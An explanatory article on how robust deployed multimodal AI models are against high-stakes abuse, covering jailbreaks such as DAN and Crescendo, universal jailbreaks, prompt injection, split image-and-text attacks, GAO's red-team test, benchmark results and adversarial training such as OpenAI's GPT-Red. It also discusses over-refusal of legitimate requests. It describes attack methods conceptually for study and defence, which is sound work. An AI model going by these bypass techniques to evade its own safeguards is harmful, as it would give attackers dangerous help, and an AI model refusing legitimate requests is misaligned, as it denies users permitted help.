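# How robust deployed multimodal language models are against high-stakes abuse, and how developers test it

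## What does it mean for a deployed model to be robust against high-stakes abuse?

A multimodal language model is a program that takes in text, images, audio or video and produces an answer, usually in text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google deploy these models in products that anyone can use, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few users want help with things that could kill many people or shut down a power grid, and developers try to build products that withhold that help. A deployed model is robust to the extent that it keeps withholding it from people who try hard to get it.

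Robustness comes in degrees. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety report for its flagship model, OpenAI accepts that some broadly reusable attacks will probably exist for any model based on deep learning. Its stated aim is to make them slow and laborious to find. A claim of robustness therefore needs to specify how much time, skill and access the attacker has. It also needs to include how often the product refuses legitimate requests, because a product that refused everything would be perfectly robust but useless. OpenAI warns that some of the high robustness scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

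### The vocabulary, on a harmless case

Suppose a publisher offers a reading assistant and forbids it to reveal the murderer in any of the publisher's detective novels.

A reader who asks for the name to spoil the book for his reading club is attempting misuse, which means using the model for a purpose that the developer's rules prohibit. If the assistant declines, that is a refusal. It might instead discuss the clues up to the chapter he has reached and stop there. OpenAI would call this a safe completion, a response that helps as far as is safe and leaves out the harmful part. If the assistant won't tell another reader what year the story is set in, that is an over-refusal.

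A jailbreak is an input that a user crafts to get forbidden help, for example by presenting the question as proofreading. A jailbreak might work for only one book. If it works for every novel on the publisher's list without being redesigned for each one, it is a universal jailbreak.

Robustness against abuse concerns cases where the user is the attacker. Developers test it separately from robustness against prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. For example, somebody might hide an instruction in an online review so that when a reader who hates spoilers asks the assistant to summarise it, the summary names the murderer. The terms overlap somewhat, since OpenAI counts a user's attempt to override a developer's instructions as "direct" prompt injection.

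Uplift is how much the model adds to what a person could do with other available tools. If a novel's encyclopaedia entry already names the murderer, even a perfect jailbreak that gets the model to reveal the name provides almost no uplift. Researchers use the word the same way in biology. In a February 2026 paper quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues ask whether language models let novices perform better than they would with the internet alone.

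### From altered photographs to chatbots

The problem is older than chatbots. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers came to call such pictures adversarial examples. The same altered picture often fooled other classifiers, an early hint that attacks can be reusable. Researchers then developed defences, but stronger attacks broke many of them.

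With chatbots, the attacker's goal changed from causing a wrong label to getting a correct answer that the developer has forbidden, which the attacker can request in ordinary language. Kumari, in *Explained*, attributes jailbreaks to a conflict between training models to follow instructions and training them to refuse harmful ones. Her examples include DAN ("Do Anything Now"), an attempt to persuade ChatGPT to ignore its rules, and Crescendo, an attack Microsoft described in 2024 that moves in small steps from innocent questions towards restricted content. Microsoft found that Crescendo could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Because each step is small, a filter that judges each message separately has little to detect.

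### Following one request through a product

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. The user might be a vaccine researcher or someone who intends harm, and specialists call work that could serve either purpose dual-use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives enough detail to trace how ChatGPT would handle the request.

The first check is a fast, coarse classifier (a smaller automated system that labels content). It detects only whether a conversation touches on a guarded subject, either biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Conversations about other subjects are not checked further. This one touches on a guarded subject, so a slower, more thorough system will examine it too.

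The request also reaches the model, which OpenAI has trained to refuse disallowed requests or to answer them only as far as is safe. In higher-risk uses, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it generates the answer. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the product pauses the output until a separate check confirms or rules this out. The slower system, a model trained to reason about safety rules, then classifies the answer under OpenAI's catalogue of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

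Even an answer that gets past the safeguards is recorded on the account. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it more deeply, first with automated tools and sometimes with a human reviewer. The company can then add monitoring, restrict what the account can access, invite the user to apply to a programme for verified professionals, or ban the user. It has also trained Astra with a stricter set of refusals that it can turn on for users it considers risky, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers.

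### The model and the product are different quantities

Robustness can therefore be measured at two levels. Model-level robustness is how well the model resists attack with the outside filters switched off, while system-level robustness is how well the whole product resists with every safeguard running. The two can differ greatly. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time once the company had added its first generation of classifiers.

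GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, is a less clear example of the same gap between the bare model and the deployed product. The bare model refused 5.8% of a fixed set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology. A low score was to be expected, because OpenAI had built the set from attacks designed to beat its earlier models. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI attacked the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions, looking for reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards held. The two tests were different, so their results can't be compared directly, but anyone who had seen only the 5.8% figure would have thought the product defenceless.

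Part of the gap is deliberate. OpenAI sets its monitors to block some dual-use laboratory help that the model's training allows, so the product is stricter than the model even when no one is attacking it.

The bare model's robustness still matters when filters do much of the protecting, partly because layers help only if they fail on different inputs. Two filters with the same blind spot protect about as well as one, and OpenAI says that it trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers for this reason. The outer layers also exist only where the developer runs the product. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone can run it without filters and train the refusals away. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given when GPT-5 was new, Davies reported much less progress on such models. He leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute,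 a government body that attacks developers' safeguards with their cooperation.

### Which harms count as high-stakes

Most developers put biological and chemical weapons first in their planning. OpenAI worries about a novice pursuing a known pathogen at the danger level it calls High, and about an expert pursuing a new one at the level it calls Critical. Its worst cases for cyberattack are self-spreading attack code against a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cyber capability, so the company is guarding a model that it believes would really help an attacker.

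High-stakes abuse also includes planned violence and child sexual abuse material. Planned violence, such as a bombing, takes less expertise than making a pathogen, and much of the relevant information is already public. With child sexual abuse material, the output itself is the harm, so even a single failure is serious.

Any harm from offensive text, such as an insult or a bigoted joke, happens when somebody reads it, and a person could have written it without help. Help with a weapon, by contrast, is useful to an abuser only if it is correct, and usually only if more help follows. Davies makes a similar distinction between techniques that consistently yield accurate, harmful information over many interactions, which are his concern, and occasions when a model "said something toxic".

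Developers also defend these areas very unevenly. Davies's team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow class of biological requests, but only about ten minutes to jailbreak it on other harmful categories. Davies attributes the difference to targeted investment. How well a model resists abuse in one area is therefore poor evidence of how well it resists abuse in another. For example, a social media screenshot of a chatbot being vile is poor evidence about its biological safeguards.

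### The attacker that developers assume

Only an attacker who persists after a refusal tests a model's robustness. The attacker in OpenAI's threat model rephrases and retries, and may be acting alone, in a group, as a state employee or as an insider. The attacker can also divide a forbidden task into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products, so that no single conversation contains the whole task. Some of those steps may come from a hijacked account belonging to someone the company trusts.

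OpenAI is "less concerned about a single model response" that slips past one layer of its biological and chemical defences, because it supposes that a weapons-seeker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. This view shapes much of its testing. Growing and handling a pathogen goes wrong in ways that can't all be anticipated in one answer. If the attacker has to get past the safeguards again for each new question, and each attempt adds to the evidence against the account, then even imperfect refusals, blocks and bans can wear the attacker down. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the attacker can reuse it for as many questions as they like. Anthropic likewise regards universal jailbreaks as the greatest risk. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an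 industry body, that includes scope among its criteria.

The argument is plausible, but OpenAI offers it as a hypothesis, and whether it holds depends on the kind of attacker. A novice needs ongoing help, while an expert who is stuck at one point may need only one good answer. The argument is weaker for cyberattack, where one working piece of attack code can be the hard part of the job, and weaker still for planned violence. OpenAI seems to recognise the problem for cyberattack, since its cyber threat model prioritises reusable attacks but also includes any one-off failure that enables a consequential step.

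In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, had staff pose as attackers on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, the investigators triggered the safeguards on all four platforms, bypassed them with common techniques, and obtained usable information for planning a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid in under 12 hours each time. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing was over.

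According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO conceded that it ran too few trials for statistical significance and that the results do not allow a ranking of the platforms. The investigators also put the plans together from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience. Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured uplift because it had no comparison group of people doing the same task without a chatbot. The objection is right about uplift. GAO itself says the information was not new, and it had no controlled comparison to support its claim that the platforms saved weeks or months. But the test does show that a persistent person could get past the safeguards of four widely used products within a day.

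### Why an average refusal rate says little

One of the companies in the GAO test reviewed the more than 300 prompts it had received and told GAO that about a third had drawn harmless answers, a third refusals and a third a redirection towards something safer. Kevin Walsh of GAO said this was "almost showing off their safeguards", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, but his team had still got what it wanted.

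OpenAI reviewed 325 responses, according to IBTimes UK, and FedScoop mentions three that OpenAI thought fell short of its policies. If those were the only problems it found, ChatGPT behaved as intended about 99% of the time. GAO still lists ChatGPT among the platforms that supplied usable information.

An average measures how often a model's safeguards fail over a set of requests. An attacker chooses his own requests and cares whether the safeguards fail at all. He can discard unsuccessful attempts with almost no effort and reuse the ones that work, so failures that look isolated in an average can become a dependable method for him. Averages over ordinary traffic are even less informative, because nearly everyone in the sample was asking for something innocent.

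To test a model against a persistent attacker, one of OpenAI's evaluations gives an automated attacker several attempts, lets it adapt to the model's replies, and scores the model as successful only if every attempt fails. A model that does very well against a single attempt can do much worse by the hundredth. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of results from the testing company Gray Swan, puts the chance that GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards break within one attempt at 1.4%. That low figure applies only to an attacker who stops after one attempt. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

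Others measure robustness by the time or money needed to break a model's safeguards, rather than by a percentage. Davies uses hours, which he admits is a rough measure. For two models released six months apart, his team needed about ten minutes and more than seven hours. FAR.AI uses dollars, and in its July 2026 test, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break. That would deter someone casually trying to misuse a model, but hardly anyone seriously planning an attack.

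## Why do images, audio and video make a model harder to protect?

An attacker who can easily retry a request can also change its form. He can type a question to ChatGPT, send a photo of it written on paper or read it aloud, and the model can answer it each time. Its safeguards therefore have to recognise a forbidden request in every form the model accepts. Several research groups describe images in particular as the weak point of multimodal models. There are good technical reasons to expect this, but measurements on commercial models support it less well than those reasons suggest.

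### How pictures and sounds reach the language model

A language model works on vectors, which are long lists of numbers. When a user types, software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one in a fixed table. The model processes the whole sequence of vectors and predicts the next token of the answer.

A picture needs more steps than text, and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes them for LLaVA, an open model that researchers often use. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns the picture into a set of vectors, each of which roughly summarises a small patch of it. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions. A projection layer then converts these vectors into the kind that the language model uses for words. The language model receives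 them in the same sequence as the typed question and processes both with the same layers. Researchers call this a shared representation. If the training has worked, a photograph of a dog affects the answer in much the same way as the word "dog".

Similarly, an audio encoder divides a recording into short slices and turns them into vectors that the language model can process alongside text. Some voice products instead transcribe the speech and pass only the words to the model, so it doesn't receive the speaker's tone or the background noise. For video, software typically selects still frames and sends them through the vision encoder in order, and sends the soundtrack through the audio encoder.

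LLaVA's training has two stages, and neither teaches the model to refuse. Its developers first train only the projection layer, on pictures paired with text, and then train that layer and the language model together, on instructions about pictures and good responses to them. Any refusals must come from the language model's earlier training on text, or from extra training on harmful requests that include pictures. If a developer relies on the text training alone, the model will refuse a harmful picture only if the vectors for that picture resemble those of the words it has learned to refuse. Companies such as OpenAI and Google train their commercial models further, but rarely publish how much of their safety data contains images or sound.

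### Where the weaknesses come from

Most of the examples that teach models to refuse are typed requests, partly because text is cheaper to write and label. *Video-SafetyBench* (2025) suggests that this can leave models less likely to refuse when only the video reveals the harm. It paired the same videos with two kinds of question, one openly harmful and the other worded harmlessly, so that only the video revealed its harmful purpose. On violent crime, attacks succeeded 17.4% of the time with the harmful wording and 46.7% with the harmless wording. Because the videos were the same, many of the refusals must have depended on the words.

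Classifiers have a similar problem. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tested 15 multimodal models and classifiers on more than 183,000 samples of text, images, audio, video and combinations of them. The classifiers often missed harmful intent hidden across several inputs. They also relied too heavily on patterns in the text, which led them both to miss harmful requests and to flag harmless ones.

Images and audio also make a model harder to protect because they can vary almost continuously. A photograph contains hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and an attacker can shift every one of them slightly without anyone noticing. The same is true of a sound recording, which contains thousands of values per second. Text gives an attacker less room, because even a one-letter change is visible and tokens can only be swapped for others from a fixed list.

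Researchers study this with bounded perturbations. If x is the original picture and δ (delta) is the change that an attacker adds to it, the perturbation is bounded when

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of size, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. The usual choice for pictures is the maximum norm, written ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Malik and colleagues ran some of their tests with an ε of 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each value could change by at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the range, though all could change at once. Within that limit, the attacker looks for the change that makes the model most likely to produce the output the attacker wants.

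To find that change efficiently, an attacker needs to calculate how each pixel affects the output, which requires the model's weights. This is called a white-box attack. Users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini have only black-box access: they can send inputs and read answers. An attacker might therefore prepare a picture on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), such pictures work less well on commercial models, although stronger methods recover some of the effect.

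White-box perturbations can also be fragile. Malik and colleagues found that applying strong random transformations to the image before it reached the encoder raised an ordinary model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of models with specially hardened encoders. The attacker had the model's weights but didn't know about the transformations. The model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, has about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

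For closed products, the attacks that matter most are the ones any user can try, such as putting the request in a picture, speaking it, translating it or splitting it across inputs. White-box attacks add little even against open models, because an abuser who has the weights can instead train the model not to refuse.

Dividing a request between inputs works because two inputs can be harmless separately but harmful together. The publisher's reading assistant, for example, must not reveal the murderer in any novel. A reader could upload a photograph of a book's cover and type "Who did it?" The cover is ordinary and the question doesn't mention a book, so a filter that checks them separately has nothing to block, but the model combines them and can answer. To catch the request, the filter has to combine them too, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

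Video also spreads meaning over time. A harmful video may have no single objectionable frame, and a filter that samples only a few frames can miss content that the model receives in the others. In *Video-SafetyBench*, attacks with openly harmful questions succeeded against LLaVA-Video-72B, an open model, 52% of the time when it received one frame and 72% when it received 64. The two rates alone don't show whether the additional frames supplied meaning that a single frame lacked or just made the input longer and the harmful question less prominent.

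Speech carries information that a transcript leaves out, including tone, accent and the speaker's age. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on this information by keeping the words of a harmless request the same and changing only the voice or the background. In one task, a child asks how to use a power drill, and a good answer recognises that the speaker is a child and suggests getting an adult's help. On requests of this kind, GPT-4o-Audio gave direct answers every time, and Gemini 3 Pro took the child's voice into account in 39.5% of cases. They then gave three text models the same words with a written note that the speaker was a child. Taking the safest result, they found an appropriate response 92.5% of the time.

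Leading models could usually identify such cues when the researchers asked about them directly, so the information had passed through the encoder without changing the answer. This failure matters little for high-stakes abuse, because someone who wants help with a pathogen has to specify what he wants, and his words reveal the request however he says them. But it shows that a model can detect a warning sign in sound and still respond to such a sign only when it is in writing.

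*VoxSafeBench* also tested a method that an attacker could use, which is to play an unsafe request behind a harmless one in the same recording. Of the unsafe responses that Gemini 3 Pro gave to these recordings, 62% were to requests it had handled safely when it received them alone.

### The same request in different forms

If non-text inputs are the weak point, a model should refuse a request less often when it arrives as a picture or a recording than when it arrives as text. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 harmful requests and six models. Each request was sent as text, a picture of the text, synthetic speech and video, wherever the model accepted that form.

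The form of the requests made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93% of them as text and 96% as pictures. Gemini 3 Flash refused 92% as text, 96% as pictures, 95% as speech and 92% or 93% as video, depending on how the researchers delivered the soundtrack. GPT-4o seems to be an exception, since its refusals fell from 96% for text to 71% for pictures. But none of its valid answers to the pictures gave full harmful help, and empty or unusable replies weren't counted as refusals.

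Repeatedly rewriting a request raised the success rate much more than changing its form did, even allowing for scoring errors. With an automated attacker that rewrote a text request after each failure, for up to ten rounds, full success rose from 2% to 46% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 4.5% to 67% against Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are probably too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 58% of the cases that the automated judge had marked as full compliance in a validation sample.

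The team also tried switching between text, pictures, speech and video during a conversation. Switching never reliably helped the attacker in 24 comparisons. In six of them it seemed to reduce the attacker's success, but only one of those results remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

*MUSE* uses pictures, recordings and videos only to deliver the attacker's text. A model that can read a picture of a sentence may well treat it like the same sentence typed out. The study therefore provides little evidence about pictures that carry meaning of their own, or about requests split between a picture and a caption.

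Speech gave similar results in *VoxSafeBench* when the harm was in the words. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of openly harmful English requests as text and 92.1% as clear speech. Jailbreaks sharply reduced refusals in both forms, but more so in text. *VoxSafeBench* suggests this is because models tend to give longer, more detailed unsafe answers to typed requests and more often give a short refusal to spoken ones.

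The safeguard against leaking credentials carried over poorly from text to speech. Under the benchmark, a model should withhold credentials such as account numbers when a user asks it to repeat or reformat them. Gemini 3 Pro leaked them in 23.9% of cases as text and 77.7% as clear speech. Adding varied accents, ages, emotions and background noise raised this only to 81.2%, so the change from text to speech mattered much more than the kind of speech. The refusal of openly harmful requests did carry over, which suggests that developers can't assume one safeguard will transfer to speech because another has.

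### Adding a picture, and changing the language

In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) used people rather than software to write and judge the attacks. Twenty-six experienced red-teamers wrote 363 scenarios covering illegal activities, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with an image, and people translated both into Mexican Spanish. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the team sent all the versions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large (from France's Mistral) and Qwen Omni (from China's Alibaba).

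Nine native speakers of each language rated the answers for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 52,272 ratings in total. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the rating was above 1, so even an answer rated only mildly harmful counts as a success. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | English, with image | English, text only | Spanish, with image | Spanish, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
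| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.9% | 11.6% | 10.5% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 18.6% | 17.7% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.9% | 30.5% | 34.8% | 36.4% |
| Pixtral Large | 45.5% | 55.4% | 30.7% | 33.3% |

Across all the models and both languages, attacks succeeded 24.4% of the time with an image and 26.0% without one. Adding an image had no statistically credible overall effect. Pixtral Large was clearly safer with an image, and the differences for Claude and GPT-5 were under two percentage points in either language.

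The design favours this result to some extent. In 211 of the 363 scenarios, the image was harmless and the harmful request was in the text. These scenarios test whether adding an irrelevant picture makes a model comply with a written request that it would otherwise refuse. Only 63 scenarios paired a harmful image with a harmless or ambiguous caption, the case in which training mostly on text should leave a model most vulnerable.

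GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o on text but worse on images, which is less reassuring than the table. When members of the same team tested GPT-4o on these scenarios in English, attacks succeeded 30.1% of the time with text alone and 8.4% with an image. Some of the change may come from the ratings. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers the same four models and their predecessors, reports success rates of 27% with an image and 26% without for GPT-5, and 19% and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are well above Ford and colleagues', so neither set reliably measures how often the models fail. But both sets show almost no difference between text and images for these two models.

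Language had a larger effect, but the direction varied by model. With text and image versions combined, the attack success rate against Pixtral Large fell from 50.5% in English to 32.0% in Spanish, and against GPT-5 from 18.1% to 11.2%. Claude stayed at about 11%. Qwen Omni rose from 31.2% to 35.6%, making it the most vulnerable of the four in Spanish, where Pixtral Large had been in English. A developer choosing between those two models on English results alone would have picked the more vulnerable one for its Spanish-speaking users.

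Ford and colleagues conclude, more ambitiously, that text and image attacks succeed through separate mechanisms. Role-play and other verbal techniques were less effective in Spanish than in English, while the odds of success for harmful images with innocent captions were about 1.6 times as high. They argue that models learn safety from feedback on English text, so switching language changes how verbal attacks work but not how visual ones do.

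The evidence for this is thin. The gain for visual attacks is based on the 63 scenarios with harmful images, and attacks with images as a whole succeeded less often in Spanish than in English. The proposed mechanism would also seem to produce the opposite result. If a model had learned to recognise role-play attacks in English but not in Spanish, those attacks should work better in Spanish. Earlier research that the team cites found that translating harmful requests into languages with little training data made them much more successful. Different people rated the English and Spanish answers, and the two groups might have judged particular kinds of answer differently, though a uniformly more lenient group couldn't explain why Qwen Omni and Pixtral Large changed places.

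### When working with images made models safer

Some newer systems work on images while they reason. They might call a tool that crops, marks or measures part of an image, then continue from the result. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that these extra steps gave attackers fewer opportunities rather than more in seven open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Pixtral families.

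Each model first got a harmless visual puzzle that required an image tool, and then one of 202 harmful questions with a picture. Attack success was about 30% lower on average, in relative terms, than when the models got the harmful question straight away. For the largest Qwen model, it fell from 36.1% to 23.8%, or from about 73 harmful answers to 48. Llama 4 Scout had the smallest drop, from 41.6% to 34.7%, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had the largest, from 45.0% to 21.8%.

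To test whether any earlier exchange would have made the models more cautious, the team replaced the puzzle with a similar text-only exchange, and success returned to roughly its original level. The team also replaced the image that the tool returned with an unsafe-looking, harmless, blank or noisy one. Success against the largest Qwen model stayed between 24.8% and 26.2%, so the content of the returned image explains little of the improvement.

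Tian and colleagues propose that using the tool moves the model's internal activations in a direction associated with safe answers. They estimate this shift by comparing the activations for the same question with and without the tool step, then averaging the difference over many questions. Their experiments on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model support the idea, including some in which they altered the activations directly.

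The practical value is uncertain. The protective step came before the harmful question and was unrelated to it, and an attacker has no reason to start with a visual puzzle. A company could add such a step to every conversation, but this would make each one slower and more expensive. The team also didn't test any models from OpenAI or Anthropic, or any of Google's Gemini models.

### Are non-text inputs the weak point of commercial models?

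The claim that images, audio and video make a model harder to protect is well supported for small open models, especially against attackers who have the weights. For commercial models, it depends on what the non-text input contains. If a picture or recording only repeats a request that the model would refuse as text, the model usually refuses that too. *MUSE* and *VoxSafeBench* both report this, but their evidence is not fully independent because both tested Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Omni.

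The strongest evidence that combining inputs makes models less safe comes from *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tested combinations of text, images, audio and video on 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 in their Pro and Flash versions. All 11, commercial and open, were less safe with two kinds of input than with one, and less safe again with three. The commercial models started from a better position, with the best open model scoring about 10 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results are compatible with those of *MUSE*, because combining inputs can split meaning between them, while reading a sentence aloud does not.

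Evidence is mixed on whether putting harmful text inside an image makes an attack more effective. *PHANTOM* (2026) found that this was the most effective kind of attack across all the models it tested, including Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini models. But in Ford and colleagues' data, the odds of success were about twice as high when scenarios put harmful text beside a harmless picture than when they embedded text in the picture. *MUSE* also found that presenting plain requests as pictures did not weaken refusals. Attackers can combine text and pictures in many ways, so "text in an image" may cover methods that have little in common.

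These studies also focus more on ordinary crime and harmful content than on biological or cyber weapons, where developers have concentrated their defences. Average results on fraud or disinformation can't show whether a company's biological classifier catches a photographed question as well as a typed one. The commercial models tested in *MUSE*, *VoxSafeBench* and Ford and colleagues' study also all predate GPT-6 Astra.

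Accepting images can add risk even if attacks succeed equally often with text and with images, because an attacker can try both. In English, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 11.6% of the time with text and 10.9% with an image. An attacker who tried both would succeed in about 22% of scenarios if the two forms worked in entirely different ones, but would gain nothing from images if both worked in the same ones. The averages are the same in either case, so a developer would need to compare the results scenario by scenario to know how much risk images add.

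## How are models trained to resist attack?

A language model that has only learned to predict text will complete a recipe for poison as readily as any other recipe. In a later stage called post-training, developers teach it to withhold some answers. Post-training usually has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a grader (usually another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

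### Learning to refuse

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to either answer a request fully or refuse it. Its reasoning models o1 and o3 learned this through deliberative alignment. To make the training examples, OpenAI gave a model each request with the relevant safety policy and recorded the model's reasoning and answer. A second model discarded the examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then removed the policy from the remaining examples and trained on them, so that the model learned to recall the policy and reason about it.

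The weakness of refusal training is that the model's decision depends on what the user seems to want, so an attacker who is refused only has to find a more innocent wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. When the request read like an engineering exercise, o3 supplied the details, but it refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

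Dual-use subjects make the problem worse, because a developer whose model can only answer or refuse must either turn away many legitimate virologists or give full answers to anyone who sounds like one.

### Learning to answer safely

With GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues developed at the company. The training is based on the harm an answer could do rather than the intent behind the request. The model learns to answer harmless requests fully, to give general answers without operational detail to riskier ones, and to refuse when no useful part of the request is safe, explaining the refusal and suggesting alternatives. When asked the innocent-sounding fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to professional standards and offered a circuit template without numbers.

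During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. The reward r is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a reader asks the publisher's assistant from earlier which suspect to watch, and the reward is the helpfulness score times the safety score. With invented scores, naming the murderer might earn 1 × 0 = 0, a flat refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a discussion of the clues so far 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to discuss the clues.

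The formula can still favor a less safe answer, depending largely on how severely the grader marks borderline cases. If the grader treats a hint that leaves only two suspects as a minor violation, the hint might earn 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and beat the safe discussion.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The criterion is now whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking instructions. The model can now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example. It still refuses a user who announces a plan to hurt someone, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

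To isolate the effect of safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues compared it with refusal training in two versions of a model that were otherwise the same. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, the two were equally safe, but the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%.

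In biology, then, the method on its own mainly made the model more useful. A comparison of released models suggests a larger safety benefit. Of GPT-5's unsafe biology answers, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this difference can't all be attributed to the training method.

The prompts also came from everyday use rather than from people who kept trying until something worked. Safe completions should make disguising a request less rewarding, since a disguise doesn't make the answer any safer. But an attacker could still find an input that makes the model misjudge its own answer, and preventing that requires a different kind of training.

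### Minimising the worst case

Adversarial training began with image classifiers, and its standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make few mistakes on typical examples. Mądry and colleagues instead looked for parameters that hold up when an attacker alters every example:

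min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, x is a picture and δ is the attacker's change to it. The classifier's parameters are θ, y is the picture's correct label, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier is. S is the set of permitted changes, such as all those within the limit ε. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the permitted change that makes the loss largest. E averages that loss over all the examples. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses the parameters that make the average as small as possible.

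The computer searches for a damaging change to each picture, adjusts the parameters so that the classifier gets the altered picture right, and searches again. The classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained on handwritten digits stayed more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried. On small colour photographs, which are harder to classify, accuracy under attack was only 46%.

If the loss is small for every change in S, no attack in S can succeed. This guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside S. Developers can define S for pictures, but for jailbreaks it would have to contain every conversation a person might have with the model, and nobody can define that set or search all of it. Developers therefore use a second language model for the inner problem, searching for conversations that make the first one fail. They train the first model on those failures, then train the attacking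 model further against the improved version.

Experiments on small open models suggest that the attacker needs to keep learning along with the defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that training the two together improved the defender's robustness by a further 17% compared with training it against a fixed attacker. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a defender with seven billion parameters became more robust when trained against an attacker with 14 billion parameters than against one with seven billion. The defender kept its general abilities and still answered harmless requests.

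### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used this loop at a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and then trained with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a flagship model. OpenAI keeps the attacking model in-house because one this capable would be useful to abusers.

Most of GPT-Red's training concerned prompt injection. In each round, the system picks a task for a defending model, such as summarising some emails, and gives GPT-Red a harmful goal and one place to write, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises. When it submits a final version, automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real outsider couldn't reach. The defender then carries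 out its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the task. Both models update before the next round.

In early experiments, GPT-Red's developers trained the attacker against a single defender, and it often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses forced it to probe each one, which made its attacks more varied.

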